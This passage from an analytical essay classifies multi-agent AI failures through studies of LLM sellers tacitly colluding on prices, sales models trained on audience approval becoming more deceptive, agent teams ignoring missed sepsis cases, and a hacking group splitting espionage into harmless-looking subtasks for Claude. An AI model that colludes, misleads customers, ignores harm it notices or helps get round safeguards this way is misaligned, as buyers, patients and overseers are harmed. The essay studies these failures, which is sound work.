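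In laboratory markets, researchers can see what the agents know and do. In Lee's experiment, the four sellers used inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination or competitors' strategies. Agents could see everyone's prices for the previous 20 rounds but could not communicate. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured collusion over the last 50 rounds. Lee's index is 0 when sellers make the competitive profit, which corresponds to a price of 1.33, and 1 when they make the monopoly profit, which corresponds to a price of 2.05.

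| Models running the four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |

Even a metric designed to detect collusion can mislead an operator, as it does in the GPT markets. Their index is below zero, as it would be if the sellers were undercutting each other, but their average price is the highest in the table. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left. According to Lee, the agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices. The two bots that drove up the price of the biology textbook behaved similarly.

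Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers were more collusive than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers, while markets with one seller of each kind were close to competitive on average. Lee used the cheapest model from each company and kept reasoning to a minimum, so these numbers may not apply to the best models. But the leading models in *Faithful yet Collusive* also kept prices high.

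Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that it also depends on how a firm uses the model. The study used a harsher market, in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets all the customers. When agents played against copies of themselves, those that chose a new price every round and saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Other agents received only a summary of past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, by assigning a probability to each possible price. Their prices moved towards cost. The two findings are compatible, since Lee gave every model the same prompt and the same kind of history.

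Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. A companion paper to the *Institutional AI* governance proposal, with the same main title, reports a market experiment in which two sellers chose how much of two goods to produce. The experiment included 90 simulations with no rule against collusion and 90 with a written ban in the agents' prompts. Severe collusion, by the paper's measure, occurred in 50% of runs without the ban and 44.4% of runs with it. For OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the average level of collusion was higher with the ban.

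*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a market where language models acted as both buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another. They also colluded sooner and more strongly when the researchers pressed them to make more profit, which is consistent with collusion coming from the effective pursuit of profit.

### Whether the agents have succeeded

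The proposal itself, *Institutional AI*, generalizes this idea. It calls miscoordination a "proper failure" because the agents do not reach their objectives, but argues that conflict and collusion are consequences of agents maximizing their own utility rather than failures in the traditional sense.

This describes the two colluding sellers well. It also explains why Manheim's classification has no place for them, since both he and *Institutional AI* judge failure by the agents' own objectives. The description is less convincing for conflict. In the hotel-booking game, two agents that flood the service get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Each has made its best choice given what the other does, and in that sense has succeeded, but the lower score is a failure by its own standards.

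*Institutional AI* also goes too far in claiming that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift towards harmful behaviour that maximizes their utility, whatever their safety training. In Lee's experiment, all the models faced the same demand, costs and instructions, so incentives alone can't explain why some markets were highly collusive and others were not.

Game theory does not predict that collusion is inevitable either. If one of the two colluding sellers secretly increases its output from 22.5 to 33.75 units, it earns about 1,139 in that round instead of 1,012.5. If the other seller then returns to competition permanently, the cheater earns 112.5 less in every later round. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the seller values each round at least 53% as much as the one before. But competition in every round can also last, because neither seller can gain by changing its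 behaviour alone, however patient it is. As Bichler and colleagues point out, the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes can last, not which of them a particular group of learning agents will reach.

The sellers in these experiments may not even have been pursuing profit successfully. In theory, the threat of retaliation holds a cartel together. But in Lee's markets, after the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. If the others did not react, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Many of the undercuts Lee counted may have been small, and a large one might have provoked a stronger reaction. Still, some agents probably kept prices high because they had stopped looking for a better price, rather than to avoid a price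 war.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about older pricing algorithms, and some attribute apparent collusion to insufficient exploration. If they are right, each seller makes a mistake, but as a result all the sellers earn more than they would under competition. This is not quite the success that *Institutional AI* describes, but the higher earnings make it hard to call it a failure in Manheim's sense.

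### Which cooperation is unwanted

The incentive classification can count all these cases as collusion because it first separates cases by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable. Harmful collusion is often hard to tell from beneficial cooperation. In describing its market experiment, *Institutional AI* cites earlier work that calls this the boundary problem.

When the two sellers compete, they earn 900 each, although each could earn 1,012.5 if they cooperated on quantities. The competitive outcome is therefore off the Pareto frontier if we consider only the sellers. Whether it counts as conflict or as a working market depends on whether we want them to cooperate or compete. In the simulations by Karten and colleagues, where undercutting bankrupted most firms with some models, a little restraint among sellers might have helped buyers too, because bankrupt firms stop selling.

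Total welfare does not always show whether cooperation between sellers is unwanted, because it doesn't measure who gets the gains. Suppose the two sellers share data about their customers and charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, as long as the price covers the unit cost of 10. They sell 90 units, and total welfare is 4,050, compared with 3,600 under competition. But the sellers get all of it, and consumer surplus is zero. Whether this cooperation is unwanted depends on how much the operator cares about how the gains are divided.

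An operator could avoid the question by choosing a measurable sign of collusion, but that sign may not match what the operator wants to prevent. The market experiment in *Institutional AI* rates collusion by how far each firm specializes in one good and how far one firm dominates each good, compared with the competitive outcome. The experiment is based on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. Competing firms would each produce about 47 units of their cheaper good and 27 of the other, for a price of about 63. Lin and colleagues often saw a much more uneven split, roughly 80 and 5. If both firms chose those quantities, the result would count as severe collusion on the experiment's scale. Yet the firms would sell 85 units of each good at 57.5,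 so buyers would pay less than under competition.

The same kind of measure would miss collusion between the two sellers of a single good, because each has half the market whether they compete or collude. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds of this kind. A seller that knows an operator checks for market division can keep its market share steady and restrict supply instead.

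## What the incentive classification misses when the metric is wrong

Colluding sellers can harm buyers while pursuing exactly what their owners want. Agents can also do harm by pursuing a poor substitute for what their owners want, such as winning customers' approval of a sales pitch instead of making an honest sale. The decision tree that Hammond and colleagues use has no step for finding this error, because it takes the agents' objectives as given and leaves out the alignment of individual systems. This leaves open whether the agents' incentives can still reveal the error indirectly.

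### Sellers trained to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches from each of 1,024 descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. Twenty customers, simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between the two, and the model was trained on the pitch that most of them preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful. Finally, GPT-4o compared messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news events with the source material and flagged harmful ones.

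According to the paper's summary, sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. The sales figure is how far Llama's pitches exceeded a 50% tie against the untrained model's pitches, winning 56.3% of contests. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, and comes from the other training method. The summary's election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes and 22.3% more disinformation, come from two different models. The table gives matching figures for text feedback.

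| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
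| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales result is weak evidence on its own. For Llama, the increase is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three rounds of checking, GPT-4o flagged the same share of pitches from the trained and untrained models. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. About 49 of its posts contained disinformation after training, compared with 17 before, and all three rounds gave similar results. But Llama's posts became more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric again increased on average, while election disinformation did not change.

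The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to human participants, who preferred its pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

### Who loses when a pitch misleads

In Goodhart's terms, the developer's goal was truthful pitches that sell, and the metric was customers' preference. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so they could not directly tell a real feature from an invented one. In one example, the description of a watch case mentioned no material, but the trained model advertised soft, flexible silicone. Customers' approval therefore reflects both a product's merits and whatever the pitch adds, and selecting the preferred pitch selects for both, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

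So far this is a single-agent failure. It does not require a competing seller, because both pitches in each training comparison came from the same model. For one of Manheim's multi-agent categories to apply, some agent has to harm itself. The seller doesn't, since it sells more, but the customer does by acting on false evidence, which makes this input spoofing. The seller's owner could also count if a court later fines the firm for deceptive advertising. But El and Zou point out that the harm from such deception usually falls on the public, and firms may answer for it only when they are legally liable.

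Whether "conflict" describes the harm to customers depends on how many sellers mislead them. Suppose two sellers compete for 100 customers. If both write honest pitches, each makes 50 sales. If one switches to the trained model, it makes 56 and its rival 44. If the rival switches too, each makes 50 again, but all the customers see more misleading pitches.

The last outcome is conflict if customers count as players, because a return to honesty would help them without either seller losing a sale. If only the sellers count, it is not conflict, since neither is worse off than under honest competition. The middle outcome, in which one seller misleads and the other doesn't, is on the Pareto frontier whether or not customers count, because the misleading seller would lose six sales by being honest. (Customers could in principle pay that seller to be honest, but shops don't operate this way.) The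 conflict label therefore fits best once deception is universal, but an operator would want to know when the first seller starts misleading customers.

Where the label does fit, it suggests a sensible remedy. El and Zou recommend incentives that make firms bear the social costs of their agents' behaviour, and a fine for each false claim would do this. The Goodhart-based diagnosis suggests also giving customers the product data, so that their approval depends less on invented features. El and Zou expect that real customers, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrications more than simulated customers do.

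This help may disappear if AI agents do the buying. El and Zou note that the simulated customers a seller trained on would then be close to its real ones. The seller would also have learned which claims those customers fail to check.

### A team that misses more patients than one agent

An objective can also go wrong when all the agents are on the same side. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, all running on the same Anthropic model. In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 described patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed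 case was fatal.

The task's two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while a budget of $1,000 per patient pays for treating only 14 patients, at most half the cases.

A project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of the team's eight coders, who could not message one another. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases the program catches. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's average score was about 59 points below the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

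In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The results therefore don't show that teams of more capable models are generally less safe.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of individuals in a group to leave a problem to others, which psychologists have studied in bystanders to emergencies. In the sepsis teams, coders who worked on one module might never test the whole program, and so never discover that it missed patients. Those who did discover this might ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

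To measure this, another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team these three behaviours accounted for.

| Arrangement | Average gain in safety score over the basic team | Share of the gain explained by the three behaviours |
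| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Only the two together reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. The lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models. The document helped modestly, apparently by making coders more cautious within their own modules. The group chat's average gain was small enough to be due to chance, although the chat seemed to help the more capable models.

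Other sensible measures also failed to close the gap. These included having other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager review each module, asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program, and having coders report concerns to the manager.

The explanation has some weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts was given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The researchers also did not assign the three behaviours at random. In the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

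### Miscoordination or accidental steering

Miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues define it, requires a clear objective, so that one can say how far the agents fell short. It is the obvious incentive-based label here because Srinivasan and colleagues describe the agents as cooperative, with a shared goal and no adversarial roles. But how far they fell short depends on what the hospital values. A program that catches fewer cases also tends to cost less, so if the hospital cared only about its budget, the team with the 59-point gap would probably have done better than the single agent.

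The incentive label therefore depends on a judgement about the right compromise, and the agents' incentives do not provide that judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because it resembles that of an informed and well-intentioned decision-maker. This is reasonable, and it sets the target before the team's results are known. The order matters because, as Großmann (2026) explains in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, people who work out what they intended only after seeing the harm can describe almost any bad outcome as misalignment. The same problem arises in diagnosing a Goodhart failure, because a metric can only diverge from a goal that someone has specified.

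The results of the remedies are mixed evidence that the failure was miscoordination. If the agents only needed to share information, a group chat should have helped more reliably. However, Hammond and colleagues note that agents have to know when and on what to coordinate, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar task. A safety lead can be seen as a solution to that problem.

The other reading is accidental steering through the module specifications. The manager told each coder to build a module that works as specified, which gave them a local metric in place of the shared goal of a program that catches sepsis. Eight modules can each meet their specification and still make a dangerous program together. In an earlier study consistent with this reading, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single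 agents on 12 tasks. The teams achieved business goals better but behaved less ethically. The transcripts suggested that agents working on narrow sub-problems lost sight of ethical constraints on the whole job.

Accidental steering explains the agents that never found out what their program did. It is a weaker explanation for the agents that found out and did nothing, because they no longer had a false picture of the system. In a rough division based on calculations by Srinivasan and colleagues, testing and noticing harm account for about 30% of the single agent's 24-point advantage, and trying to fix the harm accounts for another 54%. The exact percentages depend on the order in which one adds the behaviours, but they suggest that ignorance was the smaller part of the problem.

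A defender of the incentive classification could use this to argue that the agents did not really share an objective. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and Srinivasan and colleagues accept that an agent can be dangerous when it exceeds its assignment. If each coder cares about sepsis patients but also about staying within its module, each would prefer that another coder step in. If none does, the outcome may be conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. This would explain why it helped to have a lead with explicit permission to change any module.

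This explanation fits less well with the failure of the instruction that made every coder responsible for the whole program, since that instruction also permitted each of them to step in. In any case, the argument relies on inferring the agents' goals from their behavior. An operator who looked only at their assigned objectives would have seen nine agents with one goal.

### Fast offers and good offers

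Buying agents can have the right objective and still give sellers the wrong reason to compete. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered from agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and the buying agent's job was to maximize the customer's utility:

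U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, and the researchers set it at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the offer includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. If the items cost $10 on average, V is $20, so a complete offer at $9 has a net value of $11, and a complete offer at $12 has a net value of $8. An offer at $8 without the requested outdoor seating has a net value of −$8, because the customer pays for an order that doesn't meet the request.

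Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, while third offers often won almost none of the time. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, though the smallest difference it reports is 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors). Customers lost nothing by taking the first offer if the competing offers were equally good, like those of the three identical businesses in the companion test of list position. But the habit probably hurts customers in general. Showing the agents 100 search results instead of 3 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

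Bansal and colleagues think the agents stopped at the first acceptable offer without really comparing the alternatives. Nothing in the results suggests that they used speed as a proxy for quality. The problem is too little optimization rather than too much, and settling for a good enough result is even one of Manheim's remedies.

Speed could still become a misleading proxy for the operator. If an operator ranks businesses by completed orders, it will treat orders won by answering first as evidence of good food. Sellers could then exploit both the buyers' habit and the ranking by investing in faster replies. In Manheim's terms, this would be adversarial misalignment rather than input spoofing, because a fast offer is genuine. The difference matters in practice, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in the sellers' descriptions, yet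 in some conditions accepted the first offer every time.

No seller in the experiment exploited this weakness. The market was static and the sellers did not learn from past sales, so the "arms race for response speed" that Bansal and colleagues warn of is a prediction.

Suppose a buyer accepts the complete $12 offer because it arrives before the $9 one, and so loses 3 in utility. Switching would help the buyer and the second seller, but the first seller would lose a sale, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier and the incentive classification doesn't count it as conflict. It becomes conflict only if the buyer could compensate the first seller, for instance by paying 2.50 to a seller that makes 2 on the order. Either way, the classification leaves out the cause of the loss, which is that the buyer stopped looking. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss of welfare to the agents' mistakes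 rather than to misaligned incentives.

Newer models may be harder to exploit, at least by rearranging a list. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models made 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, and each choice appeared twice with the order reversed. Five models, all small, picked whichever hotel was listed first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, and the more capable ones chose more consistently by price and quality. But the best models in *Magentic Marketplace* also had little trouble with list order, and were still affected by the order in which offers arrived. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shopping agents strongly favour options they see early.

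Kireyev also found that, on identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within one family, GPT-5.4 was willing to pay $107 for an extra point in a hotel's review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, was willing to pay $500. The amounts vary with how the choice is presented, but the ranking of the models remains stable. Two users with the same wishes could therefore send agents with very different objectives into the same market, which bears on whether an operator can take buyers' objectives as given.

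### How much the risk factors recover

Hammond and colleagues could reply that the three failure types were never meant to capture wrong-metric failures on their own, and that their risk factors cover much of what the types miss. The most relevant risk factor is selection pressures, which include training itself, and they warn that competition in training can select for deception. *Moloch's Bargain* appeared later the same year, and its results for Qwen's social media posts are close to what they warned about.

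The factor is less useful for judging when the prediction will fail. The same training that made Qwen's posts less accurate made Llama's more accurate. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language models played a cooperation game over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. To anticipate such differences, one has to compare the metric with the goal by identifying which behaviour the selection rewards in each model and how this differs from what the developer wants.

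Scope is also a problem, because a lone seller trained on customers' approval could learn to mislead them, and Hammond and colleagues exclude single-agent risks. The risk factor does explain why the practice would spread, since competition gives firms a reason to train their sellers this way. It accounts for most of this case, but only by including an error that the decision tree leaves out.

Emergent agency accounts for less of what the incentive classification misses. Hammond and colleagues ascribe goals to a group only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It hardly helps to say that the sepsis team had acquired a goal of saving money that none of its members held. One would not expect a group with that goal to change course because one coder received responsibility for safety. Nor would the goal explain why Mythos Preview's team did so much worse than a single agent on one task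 and almost as well on the other.

A more general version of the reply is that a group of individually aligned agents can be misaligned as a whole. Anthropic describes the results of Shen and colleagues in roughly this way, and Hammond and colleagues give the same reason for looking beyond alignment. The description fits the sepsis team and gives an operator reason to test whole teams, but it doesn't identify what to change. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Sourbut and others on measuring individual and collective alignment separately, which might eventually help, but they consider such methods expensive and unproven in practice.

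This general description leaves out whether a failure was deliberate, which matters in a recent cyberattack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how a hacking group used Claude for espionage in 2025 by splitting the operation into harmless-looking subtasks for separate agents. Its first lesson is that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that safe parts need not make a safe whole. The same is true of the sepsis program, where a well-meaning manager also divided a job into parts that looked acceptable separately. In Manheim's categories, the hackers' case is adversarial misalignment, because they deliberately exploited the limits of what each agent could see, while the manager's is accidental steering, because the manager created such limits unintentionally. A safety lead with a view of the whole job helped the sepsis team, but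 hackers who design their own team of agents have no reason to appoint one.

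## Whether the categories can be applied consistently

An analyst would find it hard to classify the hackers' case and the hospital manager's differently without knowing what the hackers and the manager intended. The Goodhart-based and incentive-based classifications both depend on facts about what someone wants or expects. When the records of a failure don't establish these facts, two analysts can apply the same definitions correctly and still choose different labels.

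### Two sales agents with one owner

Suppose a firm runs two sales agents, A and B. The firm wants to maximize total profit, but it scores each agent on that agent's own revenue. Either agent can poach a customer from the other by offering a discount. A customer who was paying one agent 15 then pays the other 10, and the firm's costs stay the same.

| | Change in A's revenue | Change in B's revenue | Change in the firm's profit |
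| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither poaches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A poaches | +10 | −15 | −5 |
| Only B poaches | −15 | +10 | −5 |
| Both poach | −5 | −5 | −10 |

An analyst who looks at goals will classify the case as miscoordination, because the two agents work for one firm that wants total profit and they fall 10 short of the best result. An analyst who looks at metrics will classify it as conflict, because poaching always adds 10 to the poacher's own revenue, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma like the hotel-booking game.

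Hammond and colleagues' wording partly supports both readings. They describe miscoordination and conflict as agents failing to achieve "their respective goals or the goals of those who deployed them", and they expect miscoordination mostly where one owner deploys several agents. But their definition of miscoordination requires identical preferences over outcomes, and two agents that each maximize their own revenue have different preferences. The metric reading is therefore closer to the definition, and it also points to a better remedy. Letting the agents talk would not remove their reason to poach, but scoring both on total revenue would, because each would then lose 5 by poaching.

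The failure arises only because the goal and the metric differ. If both agents pursued total profit, neither would poach, and they wouldn't need to coordinate. If they belonged to competing firms that each wanted only their own revenue, both analysts would classify the outcome as conflict. Either label alone omits the mismatch that caused the loss.

An agent's instructions may not be enough to identify its metric either. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the copies of o3 that withheld information from one another had all been instructed to maximize total revenue. An analyst can infer an agent's objective from the owner's goal, the instructions or the agent's behaviour, and may reach a different answer from each.

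Miscoordination is also hard to apply consistently because Hammond and colleagues extend it to agents whose objectives are only approximately the same, without setting a threshold. Suppose the firm scores each agent on its own revenue plus a fraction *w* of the other's. Poaching then changes the poacher's score by 10 − 15*w*, which is a gain whenever *w* is below two thirds. At *w* = 0.6, the other agent's revenue counts for more than half as much as the poacher's own, but poaching still raises the poacher's score by one point. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether these objectives are approximately the same.

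### One kind of failure under several names

Researchers have labelled similar failures differently. Hammond and colleagues classify the depletion of shared resources as conflict, and their main evidence is GovSim, the benchmark introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each simulation as having five agents that run on the same language model. Each agent tries to survive and consume as much as it can, while the group needs the resource to last.

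These partly opposed interests fit the definition of conflict, but other features of GovSim suggest miscoordination. *Cooperate or Collapse* found that communication was key to success, and communication is the standard remedy for agents that want the same thing, although it can also help rivals who meet repeatedly, since they can punish a broken promise. In one version of the simulation, agents read that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This tests whether they deplete the resource because they can't foresee the consequences, which would be a mistake rather than a clash of interests.

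The risk factors for this case are debatable too. Hammond and colleagues list "selection pressures" and "commitment and trust". Another analyst might well have added "destabilizing dynamics", because the retaliatory overuse that Hammond and colleagues describe is a feedback loop, which they give as an example of that factor.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their energy experiment and called it a coordination failure. Each of the four agents had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus electricity by day and needed 10 kWh at night, which left each agent 2.75 kWh short and the group 11 kWh short. An agent could store its surplus, give some to the shared reserve, cut its own use or draw on the reserve. The agents' instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve it.

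The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. In each of 24 rounds it refilled by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the amount in it, *K* is its capacity and *r* is a rate. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at *rK*/4, and stops when it is empty. The researchers varied *r* so that this maximum was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round. At the two lowest rates, the agents could not meet all their needs from the reserve for long, but they could still preserve it by cutting their use or sharing more of their surplus.

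Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion by calculating how far, on average, the reserve was below the level at which it refilled fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty. They also calculated what purely selfish users would do, depending on how much weight those users gave each round relative to the one before.

| Who uses the reserve | Gap when demand is 10% above the maximum refill | Gap when demand is 20% above it |
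| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish users who give each round 95% of the weight of the last | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish users who give each round 90% of the weight of the last | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs when demand was 20% above the maximum refill. They then had to take energy from the public grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run. The pattern did not depend on a slow refill, since the agents also depleted a faster-refilling reserve when the researchers raised demand to match.

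More reasoning reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's. Since the incentives were the same, Gemini's original result was probably largely a mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of the other two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could each explain the depletion.

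Their label doesn't depend on which explanation is right. They define a coordination failure as independent choices that lead to a harmful outcome the agents could have avoided. The definition leaves out the agents' objectives, so it covers both the hotel-booking game, which is conflict, and the ambulance experiment, which is miscoordination. It is easier to apply than either incentive label because an analyst only has to show that a better outcome was possible, though the analyst learns less from it about the remedy.

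### Sorting failures by scale

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also describe the depletion as miscoordination, a term they take from an earlier taxonomy by the same research group. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, sort risks by the scale at which they appear:

- Micro-level risks arise in direct exchanges between about two to five agents, such as a harmful instruction passing from one to the next.
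- Meso-level risks arise in partly connected groups of dozens to hundreds, such as premature agreement among agents built on the same model.
- Macro-level risks affect the whole system. They include miscoordination, escalating conflict and collusion.

Bisconti and colleagues build partly on the classification by Hammond and colleagues, but they change the meaning of "miscoordination". They apply it when each agent optimizes its assigned metric and the combined result is harmful, as when agents overuse a common resource. This meaning is closer to Manheim's accidental steering than to a failure among agents with the same objective. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), uses the word even more loosely.

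| Work | Miscoordination | Coordination failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hammond and colleagues | Agents with (nearly) the same objective fail to achieve it | Used as a synonym |
| Manheim | Not a category | Agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Each agent optimizes its own metric, to the harm of the whole | Agents with complementary roles develop inconsistent views of the task |
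| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | As in Bisconti and colleagues | Independent choices lead to avoidable harm |
| Li and colleagues | Not defined separately | Agents work at cross-purposes without colluding |

Sorting by scale is harder to do consistently than it looks, because it takes more than counting agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion a macro-level risk although only four agents took part, which by number alone would make it micro-level. The choice is defensible because Bisconti and colleagues also consider how densely the agents are connected, how opaque their reasoning is and how far their objectives have drifted apart. A risk becomes macro-level when all three pass certain thresholds, but the taxonomy gives no values for them. Bisconti and colleagues call the taxonomy preliminary and plan to test it.

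They do propose a measurable sign of miscoordination: the agents' own scores and the whole system's performance move in opposite directions. This would detect the collapse in Manheim's threshold model, but it would miss the two sales agents once both are poaching, because their revenues then fall along with the firm's profit.

### Accidental steering or coordination failure

A case can also fall under two of Manheim's categories, accidental steering and coordination failure, because the first depends on what the agents anticipated and the second on whether their goals are compatible.

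Three labels are plausible for the sales agents' failure. A's poaching costs the firm 5 even if B never responds, so it looks like a single-agent failure caused by a metric that ignores B's revenue. Accidental steering fits if A and B each failed to foresee that the other would also poach, while coordination failure fits better if both foresaw it and poached anyway. To choose a label, an analyst would have to know what each agent expected.

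The analyst also has to know the agents' true goals, which Manheim often leaves unspecified so that his models can apply to any system. In the energy experiment, the instructions did not specify how much an agent should care about later rounds. If an agent's true goal gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before, even selfish agents should have preserved the reserve. In that case, the agents harmed themselves by misjudging the system, which suggests accidental steering.

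If the weight was 90%, selfish users who understood the system perfectly would still drain the reserve. All of them could have done better, because a planner that gave later rounds the same weight and counted everyone's supply would have preserved the reserve, so this looks more like a coordination failure. The agents behave identically in both cases, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stress that their comparison does not show how the models actually weigh the future. The incentive classification is more stable here, since the outcome counts as conflict with either weight.

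Intent matters for the adversarial categories as well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and each had private information. In one run, a legal agent reported that nobody had provided an expert report and a data file. Other agents had both, but it had never asked them. An outside observer could not tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without checking the system's logs. Manheim's category of input spoofing would cover the deception but not the mistake.

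Shekkizhar and colleagues judge each agent by the interests of the party it represents. By this standard, a negotiating agent that withholds information is acting loyally, but a compliance agent that does so to cover up a security breach is failing. This makes the standard explicit, though an analyst still has to find out what each party wanted.

### Measured agreement between analysts

Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), is a common measure of agreement between two analysts. Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

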